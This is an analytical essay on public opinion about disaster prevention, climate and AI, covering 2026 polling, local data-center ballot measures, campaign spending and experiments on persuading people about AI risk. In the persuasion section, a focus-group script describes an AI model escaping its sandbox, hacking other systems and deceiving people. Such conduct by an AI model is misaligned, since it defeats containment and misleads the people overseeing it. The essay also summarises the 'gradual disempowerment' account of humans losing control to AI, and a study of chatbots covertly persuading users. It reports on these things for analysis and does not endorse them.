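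Healy and Malhotra matched disaster relief and preparedness spending in American counties to the vote for the president's party. They compared each county with itself in different elections so that lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, would not distort the results. They also accounted for national conditions in each election and for disaster damage. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. When Healy and Malhotra left out each election in turn, the estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative four times and almost zero once, and it was never statistically significant.

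Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Other experts' estimates start at about $4, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. The return may be high partly because the government spent so little on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, while disasters caused $16.5 billion in damage. If it had spent ten times as much on preparedness, it would have run out of the best projects, and the last dollar would have prevented less damage.

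The imbalance grew over time. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent about 1 cent, excluding fire department grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra offer several possible reasons for the voters' behavior. Relief reaches individuals as a check, while a levee benefits everyone nearby. The benefits of preparation may come only after the president who funded it has left office. Successful preparation is hard to see, as it is with pandemics. The news also covers rescues more than drainage projects.

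Surveys show that people do want prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Respondents still preferred prevention after hearing arguments for relief, and they judged imaginary governors more favorably for spending on prevention than on relief.

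Gilens and colleagues also collected the ballot measures on disaster prevention from a national database and found that these passed as often as other measures did. For one measure that was polled before the election, support in the poll closely matched the result.

The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely learn who paid for it. The survey told people what each governor had spent, which most voters in a real election would not know. A ballot measure also tells voters about the spending. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Such legislators have little reason to advertise their work on prevention, so voters don't hear about it and the mistaken belief persists.

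### Business power when nobody is watching

Organized interests have more influence over policy when voters pay little attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best when an issue has low salience. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. The outcomes generally matched what organized managers wanted, whichever party was in government.

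Few voters know how takeovers work, so a politician gains little by mastering the subject or by opposing the companies that understand it. Those companies' managers can supply the expertise that ministers lack. They can also get the government to leave decisions to voluntary codes or to expert committees where their own people have most of the seats. Journalists with few readers interested in takeovers rely on the same expertise.

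This advantage shrinks when the public becomes interested. Executive pay is as technical as takeover law, but it makes people angry, so politicians can win votes by attacking it. Business can still lobby and donate to campaigns, but its expertise then counts for less.

Culpepper's account suggests that an industry has an advantage when reducing an accepted but low-ranking risk would cost it money. Most voters may favor regulation, but the companies will follow the bill more closely than most of its supporters will. The takeover cases can't show how often this happens on other issues. Managers were fairly united on takeovers, whereas oil companies and battery makers want opposite things from climate policy, and each can hire its own experts.

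### When officials act without public pressure

Low salience can also help officials who want to reduce a risk, especially if no powerful group objects. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wanted the United States to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. There was hardly any public demand for this, and foreign aid was so unpopular during the recession that Nunn had dropped an earlier version of the plan weeks before.

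After weapons experts briefed senators on the danger, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the new version, which let the government use up to $400 million from the existing defense budget. The program's sponsors came from both parties and had strong reputations on defense. It required no new tax, and no American industry stood to lose much. In these conditions, voters' lack of interest mattered less than the senators' own judgment.

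The Pandemic Agreement is a similar case, except for its unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. The annex was more likely to face opposition because it is the part that most directly affects drug companies and divides rich countries from poor ones.

The Inflation Reduction Act shows that a committed faction can win climate legislation while the wider public is focused elsewhere. Congress passed it in August 2022, when few voters chose global warming as their top issue, but Democrats faced pressure from environmental groups and liberal voters. They chose subsidies over a carbon tax, which gave many companies a reason to support the law. Most of the economic benefits went to Republican-leaning regions, and Burgess thinks this is why many Republican politicians quietly worked to limit its repeal in 2025.

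### When broad, weak support is enough

Weak support is usually enough if the opposition is weak too. In the imaginary district, suppose that only 2% of the bill's opponents would change their vote, the same share as among its supporters. Backing the bill would then gain the legislator 1,400 votes and lose 600. The outcome depends on the share of opponents who would change their vote, so measures that spread their costs across many people, or compensate those who would lose most, can pass even if their supporters are not enthusiastic.

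A ballot measure would let the 70% win even if they ranked climate change as a low priority, for the reasons Besley and Coate give. But a small committed group would first have to write the measure, collect the signatures and pay for a campaign. Well-funded opponents may also persuade people whose support is weak.

Broad support is less reliable when the parties disagree. Barber and Pope's results imply that people with weak opinions on an issue are the most likely to adopt their party's position. A majority may therefore split once party leaders start arguing about a risk. Support for a general goal can also shrink when a bill would impose a specific tax or ban a specific product.

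Whether broad but weak support is enough also depends on the kind of policy. A treaty or a safety standard may need a majority only once, and opponents must then organize to remove it. A stockpile or a disease laboratory needs money in every budget. Weak support can be enough to create one, but keeping it going usually takes an organized group that notices when a legislature cuts its funding.

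## AI in the polls and at the ballot box in 2026

Most Americans favor safety rules for AI, but very few consider it the country's biggest issue. In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults in late September 2026, 91% said AI guardrails (rules to keep the technology safe) were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults two weeks later, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% counted the economy and 69% counted health care. In Echelon's July poll for Puck, 2% of likely voters chose AI as the country's biggest issue.

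AI ranks about as low as climate change, with each the first choice of 2%. When second choices are included, AI rises to 4% and climate change to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) charts the subjects that voters most wanted candidates to discuss, and neither AI nor climate change appears.

As with disease prevention, people can support AI safety rules in a poll without giving anything up. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but it would mostly affect AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar support in July, with 89% in favor of independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80% in favor of letting the federal government block a risky system.

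In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), but its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue the firm tracked. Blue Rose used maxdiff, a method in which people repeatedly choose from small sets of issues.

### Jobs, power bills, children and loss of control

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 80% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). That figure combines worries that have little in common, which may include losing a job and being unable to switch AI off.

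The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* compares the share of people who expect AI to do good with the share who expect harm in each of 13 areas. Medical research was the only area with a positive balance, at +41 percentage points. The most negative balances were for personal privacy (−63), children's safety online (−50) and jobs (−46).

Far more people expect AI to cut jobs than worry about losing their own to technology. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that seven in ten think AI will cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) finds that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. The two questions also differ in other ways, but the gap resembles the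 one on climate change, which people also expect to harm others more than themselves.

Data centers, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models, bring electricity prices into the debate. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to having one nearby rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September, and Annenberg measured a 12-point rise since March. But over the same months, Annenberg found essentially no change in how Americans expected AI to affect the country or in their views on regulating it.

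The cost of power seems to be the main reason people oppose data centers. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an October survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai. Higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centers, at 23%, while harm from AI itself and strain on the power grid were each at 15%.

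The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, explains the opposition differently. In its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57% wanted to keep a data center out of their community if it came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if it came with safety guardrails. AIPI's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) concludes that voters object less to the buildings than to the absence of rules. But telling people that a facility has no rules may alarm them, which would widen the gap. A better test would add a third version that guaranteed stable power bills, to see which promise reduced opposition more.

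Pollsters have asked less often about loss of human control over AI, in which people suddenly or gradually lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports the most direct recent question. Given a choice between no regulation and mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to address extreme risks, such as AI creating bioweapons or evading human control, voters chose the standards by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%.

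This is strong support for a policy, but it doesn't measure how many people worry about losing control, because the question also mentions bioweapons and someone who fears only those would give the same answer. The 21% who preferred a ban is perhaps more striking, since they chose to stop the technology from advancing when they could have chosen a milder option.

Other evidence suggests that people worry less about losing control of AI than about more immediate risks. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a center-left think tank. The voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. The British and American participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also considered AI's immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe. When Puck's pollster asked in July whether AI would on balance be more harmful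 or more helpful for humanity, 39% said harmful, 38% said helpful and 23% were unsure. Many of the people who want safety standards must therefore expect AI to do more good than harm.

### What happened when voters decided directly

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local ballot measures on data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction.

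Lundry, who ran a website that tracked the measures, counts 46 wins out of 47 for opponents of data centers. Both counts include 13 defeated pro-development proposals and one loss for opponents, so they differ only in the number of successful restrictions. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

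The votes were rarely close. The restrictive side's median share was about 77%, and it won 73% of the roughly 260,000 ballots cast overall. Margins depended on the content of the measure, as these averages from Lundry show.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Required a bond from a large data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
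| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51% |

The one defeat in the last group was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects. Most proposals for AI safety are also about procedure, such as testing and outside review, and nearly everyone supports them in polls. Five measures are too few to prove much, but the results are a reason to doubt that these proposals would do as well on a ballot as measures about a building.

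These landslides fit Besley and Coate's argument that when an issue gets its own vote, voters don't have to rank it against other issues. Suppose 760 of a town's 1,000 voters oppose a planned data center, but only 30 consider it the most important issue in the election. A council candidate who supports the project may lose only those 30 votes, but if the town votes on the project directly, the project loses by 760 to 240.

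The measure doesn't have to bring people to the polls either. Most of the 760 voters came to vote for governor or Congress and found the data center question further down the ballot. Only a few people need to care enough to put it there. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents collected signatures to challenge all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed in the summer, but voters still overturned the rezonings by about 80%.

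These towns are not a random sample of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already upset. That may matter less than expected, because their median of 77% is almost the same as the 76% of voters nationally who told NBC's exit poll that they opposed a data center in their community. How close the data center would be matters more. Lundry reports that in a Stockton University poll, people in New Jersey split evenly, 40% to 40%, on building data centers nationally, but 52% opposed building them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

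Distance also limits what local ballot measures can do about other AI risks. A township can refuse to rezone a field, but it has no authority over how a company in another state tests its models. Citizens in some states could propose a statewide law on model testing, but that would cost much more.

### Where the 56% came from

After the election, a claim circulated that 56% of voters had cited AI in their vote. *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), a post by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), repeats the claim without giving the survey question. The figure matches NBC News' exit poll, in which, according to Lundry, 23% said AI and data centers were a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% said they were a major factor.

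The question covered data centers, not just AI. Lundry gives its subject as "AI and data centers," while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives it as "AI data centers." Under either wording, a voter who objects to the noise from a data center near her house would count toward the 56%, even if she uses a chatbot every day and likes it.

When voters rated each factor separately, 90% called government corruption crucial or major, 89% said the same of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. AI and data centers came last at 56%, 17 points behind immigration enforcement. Together, these shares mean that the average voter called nearly four of the five factors crucial or major.

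TrueDot.ai split its sample at random to test how much the wording of such questions matters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked how much. In that half, 33% said they had.

With nearly a thousand people in each half, chance can't explain a gap of 24 points. The first question implies some influence and asks how much, while the second makes it easy to say there was none. The second may miss people the issue influenced slightly. But if NBC's question inflated its answers in the same proportion, the 56% would fall to about 32%, close to AP-NORC's 35%.

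OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low number. But NBC's own October poll produced the same figure, 3%, on the question of what mattered most. The table lists the figures from the months around the election.

| What people did | Poll | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it a crucial or major factor in their vote | NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centers | 56% |
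| Counted it among the most important issues in their vote | AP-NORC, October | AI | 35% |
| Called it extremely important to their vote | Gallup, October | Data center construction | 30% |
| Called it crucial to their vote | AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centers | About 25% |
| Chose it as the biggest or second biggest issue | Puck, July | AI | 4% |
| Named it the country's most important issue | NBC, October | AI data centers | 3% |
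| Named it the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot.ai, October | Data centers | 3% |
| Named it as what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | AI | 1% |

The last figure comes from Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Few people had voted because of AI, which he told a *Newsweek* webinar was "literally the bottom option," as Mills reports. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, a good many people named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies.

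### Advertising on data centers

Candidates talked about data centers far more than the issue's rank in the polls would suggest. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found candidates' online posts about data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026. Republicans' posts were even more negative than Democrats'.

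Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about technology in 136 races for Congress and governor between July 1 and October 30. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, searched broadcast captions and online advertising libraries. The advertisements came from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns, so both sides ran them in about 17 races. By the group's count, Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024.

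The count of 136 races covers other technology issues as well as AI. The listed search terms include "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but not "artificial intelligence." An advertisement about social media and children would qualify. Tech Oversight found some candidates warning of AI's dangers, but the most common messages linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington.

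Estimates of the spending also vary a lot. Tech Oversight puts it at about $60 million. The advertising tracker AdImpact counted $311 million for ads that mentioned AI data centers, across 137 races, including $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans. Those figures come from a memo by the advocacy group Climate Power, summarized in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Tech Oversight had no access to AdImpact's data and warns that it probably missed some advertising, which may explain part of the difference. A total like AdImpact's also includes the full cost of an ad that mentions data centers only once among several complaints.

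Campaigns spent so much on an issue that 3% of voters put first partly because it let them talk about prices. There is no local vote on the cost of groceries, but a candidate can promise to stop a large, visible data center that voters think will raise their power bills. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

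### The AI industry's money

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, represented different camps within the AI industry. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is equal to about a quarter of AdImpact's total for spending on advertisements that mentioned data centers.

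Their spending brought them little success in the closest races. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either network supported also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

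The most expensive fight came earlier, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters there rejected AI regulation.

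The committees' win-loss records are poor evidence of what voters think about AI. It was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, so a committee that backed Republicans in close races would have lost many of them whatever cause it supported. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a win is equally poor evidence. To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare the candidates who received it with similar candidates who did not.

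### What the results can't show about causes

Democrats won control of Congress, and most voters who opposed data centers voted for them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) concludes from its exit polls that this opposition helped Democratic candidates. CBS also found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue.

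The same pattern would appear if data centers had changed nobody's vote. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community. If 52 of 100 voters always voted Democratic, the other 48 always voted Republican, and each group opposed data centers at those rates, about 45 Democratic voters and 30 Republican voters would be opponents. Democrats would therefore win 60% of the opponents' votes.

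Most Republicans opposed data centers and still voted Republican, which suggests that other things mattered more to them. There were also many other explanations for the result. CBS News (2026) attributes it mainly to the economy, which had helped Donald Trump win in 2024 and hurt his party two years later. In July, 42% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that they considered their vote for Congress a vote against Trump.

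A Climate Power memo cites a post-election survey by Hart Research in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground districts. The group says neither party had an advantage in August. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one during the campaign, so the advertising may have worked. But people who have just voted for a party tend to think well of it on most subjects, and Climate Power, which wants Democrats to regulate data centers, chose which results to release.

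Reason notes, however, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to distinguish Democrats. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost, had become more skeptical of them as the election approached. Another possibility is that campaigns advertised most where they were struggling. Tech Oversight found technology advertisements in every governor's race that forecasters rated a toss-up and in 86% of toss-up Senate races. Democrats in those races would do worse than Democrats in safe seats even if the advertisements helped them.

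A small effect could still have mattered in a close race. Brown's lead of about five points would have disappeared if 2.5% of Ohio's voters had switched from him to Husted, and an issue that 3% of voters put first could in principle have moved that many. The exit polls can't show whether it did. Surveys that followed the same voters from the spring to November would be more informative, especially if they compared areas where a company had proposed a data center with similar areas where none had.

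### What congressional staff and the parties made of it

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked them which issues would be most important to Americans when deciding how to vote. Only 6% put AI or data centers in their top three, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The share naming AI or data centers was almost the same among Democratic and Republican staff.

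This was accurate as a judgment about rank, since AI was still near the bottom of every list that made people choose seven months later. But the question did not measure whether staff knew how many voters opposed data centers or wanted safety rules, and those opinions decided the ballot measures. Staff who looked only at rankings in April would have had no warning of votes in which three-quarters of a town took the same side.

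In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. That was the largest "neither" share among the 12 subjects Pew asked about, compared with 33% for the budget deficit. Some of these people may dislike both parties' proposals, and others may not know what the parties propose. In Puck's July poll, 22% were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3% for his handling of the economy.

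On climate change, by contrast, only 24% of respondents in the Pew survey chose neither party, and the Democrats led by 14 points. Opinions on AI are not yet tied to party in the same way, so an AI bill could still attract support from both sides, and party leaders could move those opinions if they began to disagree openly.

The first official responses deal mostly with electricity. According to Climate Power, at least 14 sitting Democratic governors have taken action or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and pay their own costs, and nine newly elected ones have promised similar steps. Such rules may satisfy voters angry about their power bills, but they don't limit the AI systems that data centers run.

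## Would convincing people that AI threatens human control create political demand?

Convincing people that AI threatens human control would create political demand only if those people also gave the threat higher priority or acted on it. Several experiments show that people's views of AI risk can change quickly, at least while they are paying attention. Researchers know much less about what people do afterward, and most of their evidence comes from issues other than AI.

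### Changing people's minds about the threat

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI. He made his case for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave to the same questions before and after the event.

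| Answers of 89 attendees | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to the next range up. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same estimate both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered it. People who had known little about the subject changed the most, with nine out of 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

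The audience was unusual in that, even before the talk, its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the comparison. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

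The priority question is the weakest part because people could agree that the risk should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without putting it ahead of anything. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and three years later AI was still near the bottom of voters' lists.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, and the test was poor because the statements readers responded to changed. Those used before the reading were fairly mild, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Those used afterward were stronger,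 such as that people may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Readers could have become more worried about losing control and still agreed less with the second set.

Real incidents may persuade people better than experts' warnings do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to rate a message as they heard it. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second version described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox," a closed testing environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Both groups then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. But Engagious also changed other parts of the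 script, and its summary gives no figures.

In Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments, a few headlines made a catastrophe seem somewhat more possible to participants. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people said a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned. This is weak evidence, because people who have just read a warning can easily say it affected them.

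All these people were a captive audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much that matters, using universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) as the subject. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

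The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be chance, mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group.

A campaign about AI has to reach many people as well as persuade them. If 5% of voters had an open conversation about losing control of AI, and those conversations changed views as much as the one about basic income did, national opinion would move by about 1 point. Some of that shift would fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

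### What people do after their minds change

Few studies have measured whether persuading people about AI changes their priorities, actions or votes. None of the experiments described here tested whether people who come to fear that humans will lose control of AI then rank it above other issues or vote differently.

The closest study is about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and that workers needed protection. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Everyone could then choose a petition and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

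The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by about 3 points. Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign and about 3% did. About two months later, when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies they wanted.

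This result counts against the idea that persuasion leads to action, though the statements were short and the survey came before data centers became a campaign issue. Battiston and colleagues also cite research by Borwein and colleagues, which found that candidates' promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was companies moving jobs abroad.

Messages can persuade people to act, but the ones that do so best may not be the ones that change the most opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the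 other.

The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. In the second experiment, an approach based on facts about the issue was among the best of eight at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between changing opinions and getting signatures. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. If the same is true of AI as a political issue, campaigners who want political action would do better to approach people who are already worried than to convince people who are not.

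Changing people's views on an issue can sometimes change which candidates they support. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI-written messages that changed people's views on an issue also increased support for candidates who shared the new view. However, the messages were not about AI risk, and an issue probably affects people's choice of candidate more in a survey that has just discussed it than in an election months later.

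*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans what would move them to act. Participants saw sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

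Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations, and they tested which messages people preferred, which is very different from testing what people do. Their method also only compares messages with each other, so an extinction message could come last and still move some people. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That result is less convenient for the researchers' own strategy. Many Americans similarly think of climate change as a private matter.

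### What people want when they have to choose

People do favor safety when they choose between rules for AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, relied on government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

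People chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that prioritized innovation. That gap was about four times as large as their preference for government over companies or for international over national rules. People preferred safety in every country studied, although the result for China was not statistically significant. People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly.

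That last finding suggests that convincing people of the danger would make them want stricter rules, but it is only a correlation. The experiment also can't show how much people want any of the rules, because every option was about AI, and someone who always chose the safer proposal might still care far more about her rent.

In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it meant that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. This is a harder choice than most polls on AI offer. But few voters would notice the loss of that lead as readily as a higher electricity bill.

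### Reasons to doubt that demand would follow

Public opinion on climate change is the strongest reason to doubt that convincing people of the threat would create political demand. Many more Americans now expect global warming to threaten their way of life than did in 1997, but very few name the environment as the country's top problem. Opinion on AI already looks similar. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while AI ranks low among problems.

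Living costs would compete with AI for voters' attention, just as they do with climate change. If Ruth, the voter in Phoenix, heard Soares speak and raised her estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%, she would still have to pay her rent. She might also doubt that her representative could do anything about a laboratory in California.

The danger may also arrive without an event that people can react to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebels. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

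1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply gives companies and governments a reason to use fewer people. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. As people's work becomes less necessary, they lose income and bargaining power, and institutions have less reason to look after them.
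4. Companies that profit from the change use their money to influence laws and culture, which weakens the remaining means of resisting it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that relied on AI for its revenue, administration and police could keep holding elections, but voters would have little influence over what it did. The economy might still be growing and public services improving, so many people would see no problem.

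Gradual disempowerment is worse for political demand than slow warming because, if the argument is right, voters who become concerned late may find that their votes no longer have much influence, whereas they can still vote for a party that will cut emissions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but treat people as onlookers, leaving out the resistance that could slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI alone could cause a social upheaval before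 the technology arrives.

He is probably right that people would resist. But he acknowledges that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider unrest. They think governments could use AI to predict and suppress it. Also, most of his examples are about livelihoods. They suggest that AI is likely to cause political conflict, but they don't show that the conflict would be over who controls the technology.

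### Reasons to expect more demand than for climate change

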